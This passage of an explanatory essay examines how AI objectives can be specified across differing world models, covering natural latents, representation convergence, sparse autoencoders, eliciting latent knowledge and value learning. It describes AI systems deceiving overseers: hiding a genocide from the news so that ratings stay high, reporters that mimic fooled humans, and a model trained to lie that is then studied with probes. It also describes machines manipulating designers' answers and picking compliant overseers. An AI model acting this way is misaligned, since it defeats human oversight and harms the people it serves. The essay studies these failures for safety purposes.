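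If the properties agreed 99% of the time, 0.47 would drop to 0.08 and the shape would be approximately natural. Few real concepts would meet the conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results tolerate small errors. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually give the same answer. Someone who saw only the second batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the answer from the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

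The coin's bias explains all the dependence between the batches, so it should nearly determine Carol's answer. The theorem limits the remaining uncertainty to at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Carol's answer is not a natural latent, because two batches that both have more heads than tails still resemble each other in how many more they have. This doesn't matter, because the proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's uses only the redundancy of hers and the mediation of his. Likewise, "there is a clip" doesn't explain all the dependence between real photographs of a tray, because they also share the clip's colour and size. Any latent that does explain all the dependence will still determine whether there is a clip, as long as each photograph shows whether there is one.

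### Is "paperclip" a natural latent?

To use the theorem, Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide what they observe into X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, so they need to share a small part of an ontology. The division also affects how strong the guarantee is. The error bound grows with the number of observations, so treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 should give a much better one.

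Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be learned from either part of the world alone, and the parts must be independent given that quantity. Besides temperature and the bias of a coin or die, Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a quantity that stays the same while the rest of a system is thoroughly mixed. None of this shows that "paperclip" or "welfare" is a natural latent. Several photographs can each reveal the shape of a clip, but they may not reveal whether anyone made it to hold paper. For welfare, X<sub>1</sub> might be what people say about their lives and X<sub>2</sub> how healthy they are. Someone in poor health may still say their life is going well, just as something shaped like a clip may not hold paper.

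A maximiser creates a further problem, because the errors in the theorem are averages over what the agents expect to observe. Suppose that before a machine acts, almost everything shaped like a clip can hold paper, so the two concepts differ by only a hundredth of a bit. If the machine then fills the world with clips too flimsy to hold paper, most of the objects in it will fit one concept but not the other.

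The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but an agent usually changes its world model because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell respond by applying the theorem to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. This would cover the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's for objects at everyday speeds, but not for the fast-moving objects that made "mass" ambiguous.

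### Do trained networks converge?

Concepts might often match in practice, whatever the theory guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite evidence that neural networks trained separately come to resemble each other.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason is that images and text are both products of the same world. Another is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The paper compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

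Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 other images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the 10 other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that match. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

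Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger networks can also look more alike by chance. Wider networks inflate some similarity measures, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among 1,024 images and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. With the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

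Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When they enlarged the pool from 1,024 captioned images to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small pool, a car's nearest neighbours may be any other cars, because there is nothing closer. In a large pool, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement held steady as the pool grew when they counted the nearest 1% of the pool instead of the nearest 10 items. Among the 55 language models they tested, the newest no longer became more similar to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests improved.

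*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies conflict because their tests differ in strictness. The 10 nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the 10 nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from comparing the models over shorter distances. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting for the choice of the best layer can by itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

 

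The shorter distances don't explain the whole fall in agreement, though, because pairs of vision models kept much of their agreement in the larger pool. Vision and language models do seem to arrange fine detail differently. This matters for objectives because two agents could agree on what is office equipment and still disagree about the borderline clips that a maximiser would look for.

Similar geometry also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for representation. Conversely, two models can fail a test of geometric similarity and still contain the same information, as Bob's model did when it had no separate variable for clips. Most of these tests use images and text, while an agent needs a model of what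 its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models of that kind as largely unexplored.

### Dividing up a single network

Even within one network, it may be unclear what the concepts are. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, and some researchers hoped they would be the first network's basic concepts.

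In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. Since the language model didn't change, the differences came from how the autoencoders divided up its activity.

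The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction of the network's activity, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. Others overlapped with features that were already there.

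Larger dictionaries also contained features that combined more basic concepts. Leask and colleagues trained further autoencoders on the features, and one of these split a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training rewards descriptions that use few features, so it favours the nine, although the six are more basic.

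*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the differences between runs. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict its output. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually, but groups of them span the same region of the network's activity in different runs. An objective tied to one of these unstable features would change from run to run, but one that referred to a location in the shared region could survive if somebody worked out how to convert between the different sets of features.

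### Unfamiliar concepts in chess

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, even though the network was not trained on human games. So, at least in chess, a system can develop concepts close to human ones without learning them from people.

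In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activity, and searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They kept a concept only if an earlier version could learn it from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe those concepts better than patterns from human games did.

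Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

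All four improved, but the numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Because all four studied the solutions, we can't tell from the scores whether they learned the concepts or got used to this kind of puzzle. The players' comments also suggest that they understood the ideas. One player, who had chosen a natural developing move with a bishop, saw AlphaZero's alternative and explained how it provoked a weakness in Black's pawns.

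The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, and this filter for teachability limits what we can conclude about other concepts. Chess also makes translation unusually easy. The players and AlphaZero had the same board position, legal moves and definition of winning, so they shared the objective and most of the ontology before the lessons began.

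## Whose concepts should a system that learns human values use?

AlphaZero and the grandmasters at least had the same definition of winning. A system that uses value learning starts without a shared definition of success and has to infer people's values from what they do, say or rate. Ontology complicates both learning these values and acting on them. People's values concern the things in their own world models, so the system must infer values defined in concepts other than its own. It must then act on those values using its own world model, which may divide up the world differently.

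In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. The problem still arises when Wentworth imagines a person who always maximises expected utility, so human irrationality isn't its source.

### Ratings of what people can see

In Wentworth's example of a genocide that the pictures don't show, the damage comes when a system treats the person's rankings of the pictures as their values. Suppose the person values a world with a genocide at −100 and one without at 0. If the pictures show nothing unusual, the person thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden genocide and rates the world −1. If the pictures include news footage of mass graves, the person rates it −100. The system learns that a genocide is coming. Preventing the killing would reduce the world's value by 5 in other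 ways, while keeping it out of the news would reduce it by 2.

| Action | Rating of the pictures, minus cost | Real value, minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the killing | −1 − 5 = −6 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Keep it out of the news | −1 − 2 = −3 | −100 − 2 = −102 |

The system keeps it out of the news. The person answered honestly and reasonably, but a rating of pictures measures the utility the person *expects* given those pictures. The system can raise that expected utility by changing the pictures.

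The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. Wentworth points out that this works only if the person can predict the consequences, has an accurate world model, and can fit the actions into that model. Someone with a premodern picture of the world could not sensibly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

An AI that learns values by watching what people do can miss values that don't affect their choices. Most of us care whether strangers on the other side of the world are happy, but if nothing we do affects them, our choices don't reveal how much we care. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem and proposes that an AI should infer some values from others, because human values have a rational structure. Someone who helps nearby strangers because they are suffering presumably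 also cares about suffering far away. That seems right, but the inference works only if the AI groups the two cases together as the person does.

An AI that predicts with the person's world model inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own model may lack the latent variables that the person cares about. Some of these variables will carry over. Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees, and natural latents make that expectation precise in some cases. But a person may also care about the happiness of ghosts, and the AI's model may have no variable for that.

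In a comment on the post, Demski warns against combining the person's utility function with the AI's beliefs. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the person has good reason to reject the AI's plans, even if it has their values exactly right. So Demski thinks the AI should learn how people form beliefs as well as what they value. Readers of an earlier post had disliked this idea because people's beliefs are often terrible. Demski answers that the AI should use the standards for forming beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a lot from the ones they follow.

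### Depression and ghosts

Demski's follow-up post, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, separates five problems that people tend to run together:

- **Amplified values.** People can't evaluate whole worlds, so somebody has to define what a better evaluation than theirs would be.
- **Compressed pointers.** Designers can't write out all human values, so they need a short specification that gets a system to learn them.
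- **Identifiability.** Many combinations of values and beliefs explain the same behaviour.
- **Ontology mismatch.** Even a perfect record of human values would use terms that the AI's model may lack.
- **Manipulation.** A system with the aim of satisfying human values could change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

An approximate answer to any of these may not be good enough, because a powerful optimiser will look for the places where the approximation is wrong. Identifiability is a problem because opposite values can produce the same behaviour. A person who fills a tray with clips might want clips and plan well, or might hate clips and always choose the worst available plan. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity, and can even favour the opposite of the person's real values.

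Depression is Demski's main example of ontology mismatch. We talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression, and an AI understands all the separate problems but has no variable for depression itself. Demski argues that the AI shouldn't aim to convince people that they have cured depression. It also shouldn't use their cruder model, because it would then treat depression badly.

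Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. Demski would have the AI use models that people themselves believe track what they care about. For example, people should have reason to think the AI's estimate of depression follows the real level of depression. It is not enough for the estimate to agree with theirs, since an AI could achieve that by fooling them. People can trust another estimate over their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. They can keep their concept of depression and still defer to somebody with a better model of it. But this helps only to the extent that people can tell a good model from a merely persuasive one.

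The ghosts need some care, because if there are no ghosts then there are no unhappy ghosts, and an AI could just move on. Nor is there much difficulty if the person's beliefs already determine what they would want in a world without ghosts. Demski therefore imagines someone whose whole morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are none, this person might:

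- drop the explanations but keep the values, and go on thinking that lying is wrong;
- drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep only such things as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing;
- sort through their values, keeping those they would have come to hold anyway and discarding those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI might be able to predict which of these the person would do. But that wouldn't settle what the AI should do for them, because the person doesn't trust their first reaction and would want to think it over with better information. Demski thinks this need for philosophical help is the essence of ontology mismatch.

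### Features that somebody left out

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Designers usually choose the features that describe each option, and the learner looks for the weights on those features that best explain a person's choices.

Suppose a person wants clips that grip, and each day chooses between a shiny box of clips and a dull one. The clips grip in 90% of shiny boxes and 10% of dull ones, and whether they grip in one box is independent of whether they grip in the other. The person takes the box whose clips grip, and tosses a coin if both do or neither does. They therefore take the shiny box 90% of the time. The probability that they take it because only its clips grip is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that they take it on a coin toss is 0.18/2 = 0.09.

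The learner's features include shine but not grip. A common method assumes that people sometimes make mistakes, and that the probability of choosing the shiny box is

P(shiny) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>)

where w is the extra reward for shine. The value that fits 90% is w = ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner concludes that the person likes shine and makes a mistake one time in ten. In fact the person doesn't care about shine and has never made a mistake. A million more choices would only give a more precise value of w, and a machine that maximised this reward would happily polish clips too flimsy to hold paper.

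If the designers add grip to the features, the data show that the person chooses by grip rather than shine. In the 1% of choices where the dull box grips and the shiny one doesn't, the person always takes the dull one. But designers can add only the features they have thought of and can measure.

Sometimes the person is the one who misses the feature. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who rates pieces of computer code and fails to notice a security vulnerability in one of them. To put illustrative numbers on their example, suppose the evaluator values each vulnerability at −10, each syntax error at −3, simplicity at 1 and validity at 5. The table lists the features the evaluator believes each piece of code has:

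| Code | Vulnerabilities | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A learner that models the evaluator as having seen everything will infer from D that a vulnerability is worth 0. If it instead correctly models what the evaluator missed, it will infer nothing about a vulnerability's value, because the ratings fit −10 and +10 equally well.

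Both learners then get code E, which is the same as D except that its vulnerability is obvious, so the evaluator rates it −5. The learner that knows what the evaluator noticed can work out the correct value of a vulnerability, −10. For the other learner, D and E have identical features but ratings of 5 and −5, so its least-squares estimate is −5, half the true penalty. A learner can therefore recover from a person's oversights, but it needs a good model of what that person overlooks.

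### Asking the machine

If a machine's world model contains information its evaluators missed, perhaps they could ask the machine for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult. Its example is an AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

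Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must work out what will happen to the camera, so it seems to have the information people need. Developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

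Two different reporters would get all those cases right. A *direct translator* looks for the diamond in the predictor's model. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond and puts the result in terms a person would understand, such as "in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply reliable answers. If people make any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistakes.

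Since the answers can't separate the two, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator:

- **Penalise complexity.** The simulator needs a model of everything people know, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model grows, and the simulator doesn't.
- **Penalise computing time.** The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful, but couldn't show that training cases would be hard enough for it to matter.
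- **Penalise waiting for the finished video.** A translator could answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. The predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief takes it. A reporter under pressure to answer early may settle for that.

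The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor has a tidy probabilistic model and the only difficulty is matching it to ours. They worry more about an AI whose concepts are messy and have no short explanation in human terms than about one that thinks in terms of atoms or strings.

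### What recent experiments found

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small version of the problem. A language model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the true bit. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

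Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing gets 0.5. On conversations with rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The truth could still be recovered, but the better probe had about twice as many examples, and they included correct labels for conversations in which the model lies, a kind of label the owners of the vault don't have.

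In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored perfectly on new ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Checking them on easy cases did not reveal this difference. The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probes may only be finding a stored copy of it. None of the models Jayabahu tested deceived reliably when they had to infer the bit.

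Some evidence suggests that networks represent truth separately from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares statements that people of a past era believed with statements they thought false. The direction in a model's activity that separates the two is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth, although the truth probes may be detecting plausibility rather than belief. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. But researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether the method worked in experiments like these.

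Other methods use no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model searches for labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another. On a task at which language models far outperform people, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. It failed when the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected the sun with good poetry. So the method can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but a person's individual taste may not be.

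Truth may not be the most natural concept either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had methods sort political statements, sometimes by accuracy and sometimes by political leaning. Most of the methods picked up political leaning in both cases. The researchers also tried training sets in which nearly all the examples were correct, and sets that mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to be done, for which a method should report low confidence. No method reliably handled any of these problems, including methods trained on easier questions with known answers. Combining several methods helped only partly.

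*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tried telling a model how good its evaluator is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, and accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. In testing, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a case the model had never seen in training.

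| | No description in training | Accurate description in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 47.9% | 21.6% |
| Judged correctly | 51.5% | 73.8% |

These figures are averages over nine runs for each method. In three of the nine runs with accurate descriptions, the model never lost its habit of agreeing. Random descriptions didn't help, so the model was using the meaning of the accurate ones. But for evaluators with a suggestibility below 1, the training reward already favoured the truth. The model had to continue a trend visible in its training data, whereas the data in the vault example contain no such trend.

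### Where would the values come from?

One argument holds that no automatic method could solve ontology identification using only a limited set of easy cases. Suppose a method produced a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Developers could trust that "yes", add the case to the easy set, and run the method again, perhaps with a new predictor. If they could always repeat this, a few easy answers would eventually give them correct answers in every possible case.

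Proponents of the argument also apply it to the question "Is the dog healthy?" They imagine robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All the organs work perfectly, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the surgery had mirrored a diamond instead, and turning the dog around would not harm it. To tell which changes matter, the reporter needs information about what people value in a dog. Its training data consisted of factual answers about ordinary dogs, so it is unclear where that information would come from.

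The argument doesn't prove impossibility, and its proponents don't claim that it does. Each round needs a predictor that computes something useful about new cases, and the process might keep adding cases forever without covering them all.

A more basic objection is that the argument assumes every case has a true answer. If it is settled that the mirrored dog isn't healthy, then somebody has already decided how to extend the word "healthy" to that case. The guarantee requires the reporter to match that decision, so it already includes information about values.

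Critics also point out that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the AI could choose plans that get a clear "yes". In many cases, people can't tell whether the diamond is in the room but know exactly what the question means. Proponents reply that recognising an ambiguous case also takes knowledge of people's values. The mirrored dog would pass an ordinary health check, so a reporter might not flag it as strange. This reply is convincing for the concept "healthy" but much less so for "in the room".

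Christiano and colleagues consider only straightforward questions of the second sort. They think that answers to even very narrow ones might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a powerful AI. People would then decide for themselves whether they wanted a mirrored dog, but someone would have to think of asking what it could eat.

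## Can an objective be left open and refined as the agent learns?

Designers can't list every case like the mirrored dog in advance, but they could leave part of the objective open and give the machine a way to fill it in later. The missing part might come from evidence about what people want, the designers' answers to questions, different ways of extending the training examples, or the ordinary meanings of words.

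### Weighing candidate utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and learns which of them to trust. It picks the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | a) × Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations up to some horizon, including everything that has happened so far, and P(h | a) is the probability of h if the agent takes action a. Each U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h.

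Suppose "paperclip" could mean either anything with the right shape or only things that also grip paper. The machine has enough wire for 100 sturdy clips or 400 thin ones that don't grip.

| Plan | Clips if shape is enough | Clips if they must grip | Expected clips if the readings are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thin | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The thin plan is better if the probability that shape is enough is above 1/4.

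Now suppose the machine can use a tenth of its wire to find out which reading is right before it starts. It will then make either 360 thin clips or 90 sturdy ones, so it expects 0.5 × 360 + 0.5 × 90 = 225 clips. This is more than the 200 it expects without checking, so it checks first. It makes this choice because Dewey's formula scores each future with the utility function that the evidence in that future would support. If the machine used its present mixture of the two readings, a thin clip would count as half a clip. Checking would then score only 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135, and the machine wouldn't check. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that has to find out whether to deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace.

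These calculations treat a clip as worth the same under both readings. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the designers could just as well scale each candidate so that its best plan is worth 1. The thin plan would then score 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, and the sturdy plan would score 0.25 and 1. With even odds and no chance to check, the sturdy plan would win by 0.625 to 0.5. The designers have to decide how to compare the two readings, because evidence about which one is right can't determine that.

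They also have to supply P(U | h), the rule that links evidence to utility functions. Suppose an engineer picks up a thin clip, calls it a paperclip and throws it away. The probability that shape is enough rises to 0.9 under a rule based on what people call things, and falls to 0.1 under a rule based on what people keep. The thin plan is worth 360 clips under the first rule and 40 under the second, so two machines using these rules would choose different plans after seeing the same thing.

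A theory of the weather loses support when its predictions fail. A utility function makes no predictions until somebody adds a rule specifying what we would observe if it were the right one, and more evidence wouldn't show which rule to use.

Bostrom, who adapted Dewey's proposal, calls the standard for the right utility function a *value criterion*. One of his examples is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. A machine with this goal would have little reason to harm people before it learned what was in the envelope, because the values there probably forbid it. Another possible criterion is to do what people would find most rewarding. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, objects that the proposal moves much of the problem to the criterion, which someone still has to specify in detail and in a form the machine can apply.

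In fact, the machine has had one fixed utility function all along. For any complete history, the inner sum in Dewey's formula is just a number:

U*(h) = Σ<sub>U</sub> P(U | h) × U(h)

The machine learns more about how to score well on U*, but U* doesn't change. If the designers made a mistake in the rule, the mistake is part of U*, and U* gives the machine no reason to help them correct it. Like AIXI's reward, U* is defined on actions and observations, so it still applies after any change of world model, but the designers have to make sure that a photograph in front of the camera doesn't count as evidence of what it shows.

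### Steering the evidence

A machine that learns its values may have a motive to influence what it learns. Suppose it can ask the designers a leading question, and they will always reply that shape is enough. If the rule is to take their reply at face value, the machine can expect 400 clips from the leading question and at most 250 from an honest one. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing" because the machine adjusts its desires to suit what it can easily get, whereas a wishful thinker adjusts beliefs to suit desires.

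A better rule would account for how the machine asked. If the designers would give the same reply whatever they wanted, their reply is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 1/2. *Value learners and wireheading* reports Dewey's point that with well-behaved probabilities, an agent can't deliberately make one of the utility functions more likely to be right. But to write such a rule, designers need a good model of how people answer questions. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of agent have a motive to shift the probabilities in this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't.

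The LessWrong post suggests testing a design by imagining a button that rewrites people's brains. If pressing it would raise the machine's expected utility, the design is flawed. One remedy is for the machine to predict changes to its utility function using a model in which its own actions can't influence those changes. Such a model would be false, but it would remove the incentive to press the button.

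No machine could apply Dewey's formula exactly, because the formula sums over every possible history. An approximation that looks only a few steps ahead gives the machine a reason to alter itself that the exact formula doesn't. Suppose the machine counts only the clips it will have over the next three days. Tomorrow it will count the clips for days two to four, so it might save wire on day three to make more clips on day four. That would leave fewer clips on day three, so the machine would do better by today's standard if it stopped its later self from looking ahead to day four.

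The example also assumed that the machine could recognise shape and grip. A real machine has to ignore most details of the world, and it may learn which details to ignore by seeing which choices help it achieve its goals. Petersen warns that this is hard to separate from learning descriptions that only make the goals look achieved. A machine that stopped distinguishing thin wire from thick would have a simpler world model, and every thin clip would look like a success.

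### Asking the designers

The simplest way to settle an unclear term is to ask the people who wrote it. If the machine thought the two readings were equally likely, it would give up as much as a fifth of its wire for a reliable answer, because 0.8 × 250 = 200. If it were 95% sure that shape was enough, it would give up only about 1.3%, so a machine that is confident but wrong may never ask.

Asking the designers works when the machine notices the ambiguity, the designers understand the question and have a view, and they answer before the machine does anything it can't undo. The machine that knew only steel clips can ask whether a plastic one counts, and designers who wanted to hold paper together can say yes even if they had never thought about plastic.

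Sometimes the designers have no view to report. If the machine asks how much a carbon-14 diamond is worth, they have to make a new decision, and they might decide differently if the machine explained isotopes in another way. More questions won't help unless the designers have a decision method they trust. In other cases, the machine doesn't detect the need to ask. It would have to detect that the mirrored dog was unusual before it could ask whether the dog was healthy.

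The meaning of "designer" can also become unclear. Suppose the machine must consult the three people who wrote its program. Years later, one has died, another has sold the company, and the third answers messages through a program that imitates her. Should the machine consult the new owner or the imitation? It is supposed to ask its designers such questions, but it cannot do that until it knows who they are. Asking the imitation may not help, since it may well answer that it counts as a designer. A new theory of physics could cause the same problem if the machine identified its designers by what they are made of.

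At some point, then, the machine needs a way to identify its designers without asking them, though the definition doesn't have to be perfect. "The people whose decisions produced this program" describes a causal role, so it might still apply after a change in physics where a description of bodies would be less likely to. The machine can also ask about doubtful cases while some clear ones remain, and the three programmers could have said in advance who should replace them. But this works only if change is slow enough for someone to notice and the machine doesn't benefit from who replaces them. If the imitation approves thin clips more readily than the programmer did, a machine that counts the imitation's approval would gain by accepting it.

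### When a concept splinters

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) use the term *model splintering* for a change in conditions after which previously valid concepts no longer hold. *Concept extrapolation* means safely extending such a concept to the new conditions.

A more exact definition starts from a refined world model, which distinguishes things that the old model treated as the same. A reward function on the new model continues the old one if the two agree on all the old cases. The old reward function has splintered if it has no natural continuation, or has several that disagree about cases that can now arise. When plastic clips appear, "count clips that grip" and "count clips that stick to a magnet" both continue the old reward function but disagree about plastic. If the machine only learns that some of its steel clips have a zinc coating, the reward function doesn't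 splinter, because these clips still grip and stick to a magnet.

The restriction to "natural" continuations is needed because "count every clip except the next one" also fits all the old cases, so without some restriction every reward function would splinter at every moment. Usually, only simple continuations are allowed. But simplicity depends on which features the model uses, so the same concept could count as splintered under one machine's world model but not under another's.

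To detect splintering, a machine also has to go back to its original training examples. Suppose all the clips in those examples are silver and grip paper, but the machine's first world model records only colour, so it learns to count silver things. Later it learns to test grip, and meets silver things that don't grip. If it compares its new model only with its latest objective, which is to count silver things, it finds no ambiguity. It has to recheck the examples to see that colour and grip fitted them equally well.

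Once the machine detects the ambiguity, it can ask for clarification. Until it gets an answer, it can be cautious. For example, it could choose the plan with the best worst-case result under the remaining readings, which is the sturdy plan because it makes 100 clips under either reading.

### Finding the alternatives automatically

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for finding different solutions that fit a classifier's training data. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or the background, and ordinary training finds one solution without revealing the other. In one real set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung also had a thin drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed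 lung.

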